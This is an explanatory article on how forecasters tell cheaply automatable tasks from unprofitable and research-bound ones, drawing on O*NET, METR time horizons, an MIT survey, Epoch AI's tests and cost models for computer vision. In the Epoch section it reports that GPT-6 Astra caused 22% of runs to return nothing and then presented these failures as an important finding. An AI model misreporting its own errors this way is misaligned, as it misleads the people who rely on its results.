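# How to tell cheaply automated tasks from tasks that need long research in automation forecasts

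## Cheap automation, long research and the low-hanging-fruit argument

An automation forecast is an estimate of when machines will do work that people do now. Economists, AI researchers and governments make these forecasts to anticipate changes in employment, wages and growth. A forecast depends largely on a judgement about why people still do the remaining work. They do some tasks only because nobody has paid to automate them, and others because nobody yet knows how to build a machine that could do them. The two kinds of task can look identical from outside, but their forecast dates should be very different. A clerk's data entry may disappear in the year the firm buys the software, whereas a task that needs a new method has to wait for research that nobody can schedule.

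### Tasks and the O*NET list

Forecasters usually divide work into tasks, which are smaller than jobs and have a stated output. "Inspect ingredients for spoilage" is one example. The usage comes from labour economics. In a review of methods for predicting automation, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Autor's examples range from moving an object to resolving a discrepancy.

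Much of the research draws its tasks from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US Department of Labor database that by its own description covers nearly 1,000 occupations. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 task statements, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*. A task is "core" to an occupation if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on importance; the rest are "supplemental". Release 25.1 had 1,016 occupations, but O*NET supplied task statements for only 923. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so work that recurs across the economy, such as driving to a customer's site, can appear many times in different words. The number of O*NET statements therefore doesn't measure the number of separate technical problems, nor does it measure working hours.

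Forecasts cover tasks rather than whole jobs mainly because jobs change over the forecast period. Computers changed most of what a secretary does in a day, but there are still secretaries. Tasks are also easier for economists to model. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard framework, in which a firm compares the cost of labour and machinery for each task and picks the cheaper. A machine can replace a worker within a task, but doing more of one task does not replace another. For example, welding more chassis does not reduce the number of brakes a factory needs.

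A known weakness of the method is that task lists omit some skills, because people apply them all day without naming them. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* makes this point about software engineering. People also rearrange their work once a machine takes over part of it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes better podcast questions than the staff do. The staff would then spend their effort on understanding the questions and following them up well during the recording, which nobody had thought of as the hard part. A forecast built on a task list therefore needs revising as the work changes.

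### Three reasons people still do a task

Suppose a forecaster has set a quality bar, meaning the standard of output, speed and reliability at which a task counts as automated. Any task that people still do then falls into one of three classes.

A *cheaply automatable task* is one that known methods can do profitably and to the required quality, with ordinary engineering, data collection and installation. For example, an office worker might retype figures from hundreds of emailed invoices into an accounts program because the firm has not yet bought the existing software that does this.

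An *unprofitable task* is one that known methods could do to the quality bar, but at a higher cost than human labour. Watering six plants in a small office is an example. Pumps, timers and moisture sensors would do it well, but they would cost more than paying someone for the few minutes a week it takes by hand.

A *research-bound task* is one that no known method can automate to the required quality on any practical budget, so automating it requires new research. Dressing an unwilling two-year-old is a plausible example.

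Tasks can move between the classes. A rise in wages or a fall in the price of a sensor can make an unprofitable task worth automating. The required quality matters as much, since the same task may be cheap to automate if a rough result will do but need long research if it won't. Epoch AI's review separates full automation of a task from partial automation, which makes a worker more productive, and from deskilling, which lets a less skilled worker do the task. The three classes used here concern full automation. A tool that doubles a translator's speed may greatly affect wages, but it doesn't count as full automation because the translator still does the task.

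Many published figures instead measure what economists call exposure, an estimate of whether a technology could affect a task. In one method that Epoch AI describes, raters judge whether a system like ChatGPT could make a task at least twice as fast. That rating doesn't show whether the machine would replace the worker or whether the change would be profitable. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise such measures more generally for capturing feasibility but leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that decide how likely and how fast adoption is. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas adds that bringing AI into an existing organisation is expensive, so a firm has more reason to do it when it can automate a whole job than when it can automate one task out of ten. Automating an exposed task may therefore be profitable only if the firm can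 automate other tasks along with it.

### Why "not yet automated" is weak evidence

All three classes produce the same observation, which is a person doing the task. The economics makes the ambiguity easy to see. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model automation as a switch that firms make when a machine becomes the cheaper way to produce a task. Rearranged slightly, their condition for using the machine is

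r / ψₖ ≤ w / ψₗ

Here r is the price of a unit of capital, ψₖ is how much of the task that unit produces, w is the wage, and ψₗ is the worker's output. Each side is a cost per unit of the task. The condition can fail because ψₖ is close to zero, so that no practical budget would help and the task is research-bound. It can also fail when ψₖ is reasonably high but the machine is expensive or the worker is cheap, so automating the task is unprofitable. Knowing only that people still do the task isn't enough to tell which reason applies.

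This model has no cheaply automatable tasks that people still do, since its firms switch as soon as the costs are equal. Real firms are slower to switch, and the companies that build the tools are slower too. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) attributes the lack of automation outside programming to AI companies wanting to automate their own research first, so that they built coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming work by themselves) and had little attention left for other occupations. If that is right, the absence of a good agent for some other job in 2025 was poor evidence that the job was hard to automate.

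Slow progress on a task rarely has one clear explanation, though. Epoch AI's newsletter article gives a commercial reason for AI companies to put coding ahead of writing. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, against about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, so the total wage bill for software is roughly nine times as large. The author also thinks writing is harder to improve, because the quality of prose is hard to measure. Low priority and difficulty would both slow progress in writing, so a forecaster can't tell from slow progress alone which is the cause.

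A task can also look cheap to automate and turn out not to be. Sinofsky (2024), in *Automating Processes with Software is HARD*, warns that people judge a process from outside, where it seems slow and repetitive, when most of the difficulty lies in handling the exceptions. The office worker with the invoices may retype figures nine times out of ten and, the tenth time, phone a supplier to ask what a line means. That phone call belongs in the description of the task or in a separate task.

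### The low-hanging-fruit argument

The low-hanging-fruit argument gives a reason to expect automation to slow down:

1. Firms automate the easiest tasks first.
2. The tasks that people still do are therefore harder to automate, on average, than the tasks that machines have already taken over.
3. Harder tasks need more time and effort, and tools and budgets will not improve fast enough to make up the difference.
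4. So the pace of automation will fall.

The low-hanging-fruit argument's conclusion doesn't follow without the clause about tools and budgets, which is easy to leave out. If researchers had better tools or larger budgets every year, they might automate the harder tasks faster than the easier ones.

In the low-hanging-fruit argument, "easiest" also has to mean easiest for machines, which differs from easiest for people. Engineers know a related idea as the leftover principle, which SemiWiki, a website about the semiconductor industry, takes from an article by Tom Limoncelli. Under this principle, designers automate the easy parts of a process and leave the rest to people, and what is left gets harder until only a few people can do it. The principle concerns difficulty for people. Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning was easier for machines than the perception and movement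 that people find effortless, so the tasks left over may be ones that any adult can do.

Firms also don't choose which tasks to automate by ease alone. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate at any given time are, on average, those where labour is expensive. A firm with a large wage bill for a difficult task may well automate it before an easy task that costs almost nothing. To the extent that firms choose tasks by labour cost, easy tasks remain among the hard ones still to be automated, which weakens the second premise.

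A few hard tasks can matter disproportionately, which supports the argument. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their model, every task is essential. Even if all but one were in unlimited supply, total output would equal the output of the one task that people still do slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who had predicted enormous effects from AI, accepts a version of this in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation*, where he says that automating almost everything could have far smaller consequences than automating everything. A forecaster who expects machines to take over 95% of tasks therefore still has to consider the other 5%.

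### The backlog reply

The backlog reply accepts that some remaining tasks are hard and denies that they are typical:

1. Many tasks remain with people because nobody has tried to automate them or because it would not pay.
2. Better or cheaper tools can remove those obstacles for many tasks at once.
3. So a large share of the remaining tasks could go quickly, without separate research on each.

In Overcoming Bias' *Automation As Colonization Wave*, Robin Hanson gives a historical version of the argument, comparing automation to settlers moving across a continent. Farmland far from any town is of little use until the neighbouring land fills up, because there is nobody to trade with, so settlement spreads slowly even when farming methods stay the same. Tasks are neighbours when the same person does them or when one passes materials or information to the other. When a machine takes over one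 task, the surroundings of the next become more regular and its inputs more standard, which makes it easier to automate. Hanson suggests that much recent automation may be old technical potential still spreading from task to task. His comparison supports the claim that a backlog exists more than the claim that it will clear quickly, because the spreading takes time.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made a bolder version of the argument. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, quotes him as expecting AI systems to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled completely, because the work is so valuable and the data easy enough to collect. This would put most white-collar tasks in the cheaply automatable class. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, disagreed. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools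 for his production work. The models of mid-2025 could rewrite a transcript, but they could not learn his preferences over months as a human editor does, so he kept paying a person. He guessed that if progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

### What the dispute turns on

Bricken and Patel looked at the same occupations but disagreed about which class the tasks belong to, and the wider dispute is also about how to classify tasks. Imagine two economies with the same record of past automation, each with 100 tasks still done by people. In the first, 70 of these are cheaply automatable and ten are research-bound; in the second, the numbers are reversed. The backlog reply is about right for the first economy and the low-hanging-fruit argument for the second. Neither argument, as stated, includes evidence about which of the two economies is the real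 one.

Both could also be true in sequence. A better tool could quickly clear the backlog, and automation would slow once only tasks that need long research remained.

Research-bound tasks may share an obstacle, so the pace of automation depends on more than the mix of cheap and research-bound tasks. Patel thought that AI couldn't do a great deal of office work because it lacked a single ability, learning on the job, and he expected the value of AI models to jump suddenly once they had it. In that case, a large share of research-bound tasks would mean a long wait and then rapid automation. If each task needs its own breakthrough, the slow decline is more plausible. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of Jones by the blogger Bayesian Investor, traces much of their disagreement about future growth to a similar question, how general-purpose AI will turn out to be.

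### Why driving and domestic work are useful tests

Driving and domestic work are good examples for this argument because most adults can do both, many do them every day, and people have long predicted that machines would take them over. In Time's 1960s essay *The Futurists*, experts expected household robots to wash dishes, vacuum rugs and clean windows by 2000, and forecasters of the same decade expected cars with autopilots. If how easy a task is for people were a good guide to how easy it is for machines, both kinds of work should have been automated early.

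Driving and domestic work also test different parts of the dispute. Driving has a large wage bill and has drawn heavy investment, so lack of money is a poor explanation for the delay in automating it. Domestic work consists of many small tasks, some of which machines took over generations ago while people still do others by hand. Much of it is unpaid, as is a commuter's driving, so there is no wage to compare with the price of a machine, and occupational databases such as O*NET leave the work out.

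In either case, as with any other task, a forecaster asks these questions in order:

1. What exactly is the task, and what is the quality bar?
2. How close do current systems come to that bar?
3. If known methods can reach it, would automating the task pay?
4. If they cannot, do the criteria from economics and robotics suggest more engineering or new research?
5. How well have those criteria predicted automation in the past?
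6. Given the mix of classes among the remaining tasks, how fast will automation go?

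## Stating the task and measuring how close current systems come

A forecaster can't measure how close machines are to doing a task until the description is specific enough for an attempt to pass or fail. It helps to write down four things first:

- the output, meaning what has to exist when the work is finished
- the setting, including the information and tools available at the start
- the quality bar
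- the human help that the forecast still permits, such as one question to a supervisor per hundred cases

People often forget the last of these and then mistake an estimate of how much a tool helps a worker for an estimate of automation.

### "Handle customer complaints" as four tasks

"Handle customer complaints" leaves all four things open. For a retailer, it could mean any of these:

| Output | Setting | Quality bar | Human help |
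|---|---|---|---|
| A written reply to one complaint | The order history and refund policy come with the request | A manager would send it without edits | Someone gathers the facts and presses "send" |
| A settled complaint, with the refund paid and the customer's record updated | The live customer database, inbox and payment system | Every record correct and every decision within policy | One referral to a supervisor in 50 cases |
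| A caller who accepts the outcome | A phone call with an angry customer | As many callers satisfied as an average employee manages | None during the call |
| A decision on whether to withdraw a product | Six months of complaints, some mistaken or fraudulent | A product manager would act on it | None |

Current language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can usually write the reply in the first row well enough to send. That doesn't show they can settle the complaint, because a model could write a perfect apology and then refund the wrong order. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a paper from the software company Zapier, observes that tests of software automation rarely combine three things that real business processes require: coordinating several applications, working out how to operate each one, and following a policy document. A high score on written replies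 also doesn't reliably predict how well a model would handle the phone call. The product decision requires judgement about unreliable evidence, and models showed poor judgement in several tests in late 2026.

A retailer could therefore automate the first task this year and still employ people for the other three. The forecast needs a separate entry for each task, with that task's share of the staff's working hours.

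### Testing models on 6,000 text tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group, provides the broadest measurements of tasks like the written reply. The figures here are from the July 2026 version and differ from those in the April version.

The researchers began with the 18,786 task statements in an earlier release of O*NET. They had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768, or 62.6%. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, each about 150 words long. Every example had to include all the information needed and require only a text reply. The researchers gave the examples to 41 models, dating from June 2023 to August 2025, and capped the answers at 700 words.

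People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them. Each rater first confirmed that the example was realistic and representative of the task, then scored five models' answers from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see them. A score of 1 to 3 means that someone would have to redo much or all of the work, and 4 to 6 means that the answer is useful once a person has edited it. A 7 is just good enough to use as it stands, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better. After discarding and replacing about 43% of the initial data for reasons such as failed attention checks, the researchers had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

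They counted an answer as a success only if it needed no edits, which fits a forecast of full automation. Their results at each quality bar were:

| Quality bar | Success, all models | Slope against task length (β) | Time for the failure rate to halve | Projected success by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | −0.27 | 2.2–2.8 years | 88–97% |
| Average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% | −0.26 | 2.3–3.1 years | 85–96% |
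| Better than average worker (9) | 27% | −0.21 | 3.2–4.5 years | 78–91% |

The success rates in the second column come from the same models, tasks and raters, and differ only in how good the work has to be. Raising that standard lowers the success rate from well over half to about a quarter. Two forecasters could read this survey and disagree about whether AI can do most text work only because they set different standards.

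None of the three bars includes reliability. If 60% of answers are good enough and the firm can't tell which ones, someone has to read them all. A retailer might accept that for draft replies but would not for refunds. Raising reliability can also be expensive.

### How success changes with the length of the task

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether models do much worse on long tasks than on short ones. They fitted a logistic curve, a standard way of relating a probability to something that varies:

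Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T))

Here T is the time the task takes a person, α sets the height of the curve, and β is its slope. For minimally sufficient quality, the estimates are 1.02 for α and −0.27 for β. When a task is ten times as long, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) fall to e^−0.27, or about 76%, of what they were. If a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, its success rate would therefore fall only slightly, to about 53%, on ten-hour tasks.

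The slope matters because it affects how workers would experience automation. On a steep curve, models fail nearly all tasks above a certain length and pass nearly all tasks below it, so a modest improvement quickly moves a whole range of tasks from failure to success. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern "crashing waves". On a flat curve, the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length. They call this a "rising tide", and it is the pattern they found. The curve for frontier models from 2025 was higher than the curve for frontier models from 2023 and 2024, but had almost the same slope. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

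Success also varied between O*NET's job families, from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The researchers excluded purely physical work, so the repair figure covers tasks like writing up a fault, not the repairs themselves. Office and administrative support, which includes customer service staff, came in at 63.9%, and computer and mathematical work at 55.6%. In half of the 22 families, success fell measurably as tasks got longer, with slopes between −0.14 and −0.39. In the others, the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero, though some of these had little data, such as farming, fishing and forestry, with only 175 ratings.

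### The trend and the projection to 2030

To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues took the best models of each period and added a term for release date:

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + δR + β log₁₀ T))

R is the model's release date and δ is the rate of improvement. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate at the lowest bar rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of five minutes to 24 hours, it rose 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

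In this equation, the odds of success grow by the same factor each year, roughly 1.4 on these figures. Gains in percentage points are therefore largest near 50% and shrink as success approaches 100%. If the trend continues, success rates will reach the 2030 figures in the table, but will be near-perfect at average-worker quality only by about 2035. Failure rates have been halving more slowly at the stricter quality standards, so excellent work will probably take longer to achieve than the headline figure implies.

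The projection assumes that models keep improving at the pace of 2024 and 2025 and that the logistic shape holds near the top of the curve, where there is little data. A different curve gave similar results, which gives some support to the second assumption. Mertens and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound because growth in computing power and progress in algorithms and hardware could all slow. The projection also applies to work where the request already contains everything the model needs. They point out that collecting this information inside a real firm may be difficult or costly, and that some tasks may be infeasible to automate for that reason.

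### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Success falls much faster with task length on METR's tasks than on the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR's figures as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Newer models have much longer horizons. GPT-5's success rate fell from 80% to 50% when tasks were five and a half times as long. On the curve from Mertens and colleagues, the same fall would take a task more than 100,000 times as long.

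Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation to the data from METR's original 2025 study and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. With that slope, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length succeeds on 34% of tasks ten times as long.

The difference in slope makes one popular comparison misleading. METR's original chart showed the length of task that models can do doubling every four months, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts. In the MIT survey it doubled every 2.7 months. Office work might then seem to be falling to AI faster than programming. But with the equation above, the doubling time is

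|β| × log₁₀ 2 / δ

so a flatter curve produces a shorter doubling time even when models improve at the same rate. If the curve in the MIT survey had been as steep as METR's, the same yearly gain in the odds would have produced a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates for this reason, and a forecaster comparing different kinds of work should do the same.

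### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. METR's tasks include some that take seconds, which models almost always pass, but leaving out the shortest only changed METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers may have misjudged how long their tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Fitting each model separately didn't produce slopes like METR's either.

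Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more likely cause. METR's original tasks were things like finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm. Mertens and colleagues show that their equation would follow if every task were a chain of steps in which one fatal error ruins the result. The slope would then depend on how quickly the chain grows as tasks get longer. One early mistake can stop a program from working, whereas a weak paragraph in a ten-page staff handbook makes the handbook only slightly worse.

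How each group chose and scored its tasks could also matter. The MIT survey put all the necessary information in the request, which may have removed much of what makes long tasks long. A worker who says that a market analysis takes two days may be counting a day and a half of collecting figures that the model was given. If so, many of the "long" tasks were shorter for the model than labeled, and the curve would look too flat. The raters also judged by reading, so they could easily miss an error in a complicated analysis that would have surfaced when somebody used it.

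METR's method has a different weakness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that scoring answers automatically favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real jobs, so METR's horizons overstate what AI can do in those jobs.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives internal OpenAI figures for work that the company's researchers actually handed to AI agents. It reports that the agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. When task length doubles, METR's slope would predict a fall from 46% to about 38%, and the MIT slope a fall to 44%. Two categories are too few to fit a curve, but the steep decline in programming and research doesn't seem to result from METR's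 choice of tests.

At OpenAI, agents' success depended even more on the kind of task than on its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, 72% at answering technical questions, and only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A forecast of the automation of "AI research" based on the average would therefore be wrong for nearly every kind of task involved.

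Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks than the original set and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. A forecaster can use METR's horizons for work that resembles its programming tasks, but a horizon of many hours does not mean that a model can do any job of that length.

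### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A more direct approach is to give models the work itself. In early 2026, Epoch AI proposed that people pick tasks they do regularly, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. Its researcher Anson Ho tried this on his own job, and AI failed every task. Epoch AI then extended the idea to other staff, and in October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

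Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored models on each task against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The models had to find the context and use the tools themselves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, at 65%.

Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision, so a 65% score did not mean that 65% of the work was ready to use. The remaining 35% may also contain the harder requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about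 the models under test. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one.

Epoch repeated the test on newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks.

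This seems to conflict with the MIT survey, in which older models produced usable answers to most requests. The four-part statement of the task explains much of the difference. In the survey, the model received everything it needed and wrote at most 700 words, and an answer passed if it was just good enough. At Epoch, the model had to find information, work with files and tools, and meet every requirement that a colleague would. Epoch's setting is more realistic for a forecast about replacing an employee, although one organisation's tasks can't represent the economy and research staff may set an unusually high standard.

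"None met the standard" can also understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining set will always look hard, as in the low-hanging-fruit argument about the economy. Forecasters should keep counting the completed tasks.

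### When to extrapolate

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, proposes a rule for when forecasters should extend the trend in such measurements. Where AI already has some minimal competence at a task, extrapolating from past progress is often the more reliable way to forecast the rate of improvement. Where AI can't do the task at all, or does it very poorly, it is better to reason from first principles about its difficulty, using, for example, the computing power of the human brain and the training data available.

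Erdil argues against extrapolating everywhere by pointing to past mistakes. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or more. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions, all prominent abilities of AI by 2025. Erdil makes a similar objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable if AI only amounts to better language models, but thinks that by the end of that period AI will do many tasks it couldn't do at all when Acemoglu wrote.

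OpenAI's agents already have some competence at the company's internal tasks. They succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 46% by the autumn, so there is a trend to extend, but choosing the right trend is difficult. Naam found that the length of task that agents inside OpenAI could do at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Someone who followed Erdil's rule but used METR's trend would have been too optimistic. The company's own trend is a better basis, though OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they gave the agents as the models improved, which could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

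Designing a useful AI evaluation, METR's November task, is a case where competence is close to nil. There is no trend to extend from zero useful designs, and a straight line through zero would say "never". Erdil would start instead from the fact that human brains can do the work. He lists four things that would together be enough to build a system able to do any cognitive task a person can:

1. about 10¹⁵ operations per second to run it, roughly what the brain is thought to perform
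2. about 10²⁴ operations to train it, equivalent to 30 years of a person's life
3. a learning algorithm as good as the brain's
4. as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime

Erdil thinks that for most tasks, AI developers already have everything except the algorithm. He assumes that discovering it could take anywhere from the computing developers have used so far, at most about 10³⁰ operations, to 10⁴⁵, his ceiling for what evolution could have used. He treats each power of ten in that range as equally likely. If developers' cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, they cover three of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

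This gives a forecaster a reason not to write "never" for the evaluation task, but it can't supply a date. It concerns human-level ability in general, and a system might learn to design evaluations long before it could do everything else. The result also depends mostly on the choice of range. Erdil's history is better evidence that extrapolation fails for new abilities than that reasoning from first principles succeeds. The best-known first-principles forecast he cites is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, which nobody can check yet.

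Erdil's rule also depends on how the forecaster defines success. The best models in Epoch's tests passed none of the tasks by the employee standard, so under the rule the forecaster would reason from first principles. But the same models met 65% of the requirements, and that measure has a trend to follow. It makes sense to record both figures, because partial scores can show progress long before any attempt passes, but only the pass rate shows whether an employer could hand over the task.

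## Checking whether the task is undone only because automating it does not pay

Measurements of how well a machine does a task don't include what the machine would cost. A forecaster can check whether a task is merely unprofitable to automate by comparing the yearly cost of the machine with the yearly cost of the labour it would save.

### The break-even inequality

For a single employer, automating a task pays if

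(D / L + M) / N + I / L + R < S

where

- D is the one-off cost of developing the system
- L is the number of years the system stays in use
- M is the yearly cost of maintaining it, for example by retraining it on new data
- N is the number of employers who share it
- I is the cost of installing it at one employer's site
- R is the yearly cost of running it there
- S is the yearly labour cost that the employer saves

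The first term is the employer's share of the costs common to all users. The other two terms on the left are costs at the employer's own site.

S is fairly easy to estimate for paid work but much harder for unpaid housework. It also includes the value of any difference in quality between the machine's work and a person's. For driving, that includes the cost of rare but serious failures.

D and M hardly depend on how much work the system does, so the same machine can save a large user money and be far too expensive for a small one. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "minimum viable scale" for the amount of work at which the machine's average cost falls to that of a person. It applies a test of this kind to computer vision (software that interprets images), and also discounts later costs and savings by 5% a year, which the simpler inequality above leaves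 out.

### One bakery and five thousand bakeries

Svanberg and colleagues begin with a hypothetical bakery whose bakers check by eye that the ingredients haven't spoiled. O*NET data imply that checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties. With five bakers earning $48,000 each, the checking costs about $14,000 a year in wages, or roughly $21,000 with benefits and other employment costs.

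For the vision system, the paper's standard figures are $1,765,000 for development and $242,840 a year for maintenance, over a life of five years. If the bakery pays for everything itself, the engineering alone costs

1,765,000 / 5 + 242,840 = $595,840 a year

or more than 40 times the wages saved. Svanberg and colleagues also price a bare-bones project, in which two engineers do the work and the data and computing are free. That comes to about $156,000 a year, still 11 times the saving.

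If 5,000 similar bakeries share the full system, each one's share of the engineering falls to $119 a year. Assuming a camera costs $3,000 per bakery to buy and install and $1,000 a year to run, the total is $1,719 a year against a saving of $14,000. On these assumptions, the system would pay with as few as 49 bakeries. Spoiled flour is just as hard to recognise in one bakery as in 5,000, so only N changes the answer.

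Sharing is harder in practice than in this arithmetic. A system trained on one bakery's shelves and lighting may not work in the next. Svanberg and colleagues give the example that software for finding broken bones in X-rays may be no use for finding cancer in ultrasound images. The supplier also has to find customers, and they cite a sales blogger's estimate that as few as 20% of attempts to sell IT systems to companies succeed. At that rate, if each attempt cost $5,000, winning each customer would cost $25,000, or $5,000 a year over five years. That is far more than the bakery's share of the engineering.

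The saving is also uncertain. The checking totals 30% of one baker's time, but it is spread over five people. The owner gains $14,000 only by cutting their hours or giving them equally valuable work.

### The 2024 estimate for computer vision

Svanberg and colleagues repeated the calculation for 414 vision tasks in US businesses outside farming. They used 2022 wages and asked people familiar with each task for the highest error rate at which a worker would still count as qualified. If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be profitable for tasks that accounted for 23% of the wages spent on vision tasks. If one system could do each task for the whole country, the share would be 88%. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work by building its own systems.

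These percentages reflect costs in 2022 and 2023. The engineering figures come from a single six-month IBM project on demand forecasting, not vision, and the researchers applied them to every task. These limitations matter less than one might expect, because cutting the engineering cost by 80% raised the share to no more than 33%, and the bare-bones version raised it to 49%. Some tasks are too small to justify even a $1,000 system, while others would justify spending more than $100 million, so costs have to fall by a large factor to add a modest share of the work.

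Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, describes the result as two phases of automation. Firms first automate the tasks where automation already pays. Progress then slows because automating the rest would pay only with new business models or much lower costs. The low-hanging-fruit argument predicts the same slowdown, but here it would happen even if none of the remaining tasks needed research.

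A forecaster can estimate roughly when a task that is unprofitable to automate will become profitable. If the bakery had to buy its own system and the cost fell by 20% a year, that would take about 17 years. At 50% a year, it would take between five and six. These estimates assume that the whole cost falls at the given rate. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that computing gets 22% cheaper each year, but most of the bakery's bill is engineers' pay.

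A forecaster in late 2026 should therefore get a current quote for D. It is also worth showing photographs of the ingredients to a general-purpose AI model with no special training for the task. If the model reaches the quality bar, most of the development cost disappears. Svanberg and colleagues doubted, though, that such models would replace specialised ones, partly because many firms would not share their images.

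### Choosing how accurate the system should be

The 2024 calculation assumed that a system must be as accurate as a worker to replace one. In March 2026 a group that included several of the same researchers dropped this assumption. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose how accurate a system to buy, with people doing whatever work the system leaves. In shortened form, the firm's total cost is

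cost = [1 − δ r(a)] W + κ(a)

W is the cost of doing the whole task by hand, and δ is the share of the work that depends on looking. For a truck driver inspecting a vehicle, δ is below 1 because the driver also listens to the engine and feels the tyres. A system with accuracy a saves a share r(a) of the visual work and costs κ(a) to build and run. The firm chooses the accuracy that minimises the total cost of the system and the remaining work, then buys the system if that total is below W.

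To estimate κ, Li and colleagues took a vision model that could already recognise general images and trained it further in 80 set-ups. These varied the number of categories the model had to tell apart, the number of images and the size of the model. The uncertainty left in the model's answers, H_AI, followed a curve of this form:

H_AI = k (α / imagesᵖ + β / stepsᑫ + γ / sizeˢ + G)

"Steps" is the number of adjustments made during training, "size" is the number of adjustable values in the model, and the other letters are fitted constants. For a task with two categories, q is about 0.4. Each doubling of the training steps then removes 24% of what remains of the second term, so each gain is smaller than the previous one and takes twice as much extra training.

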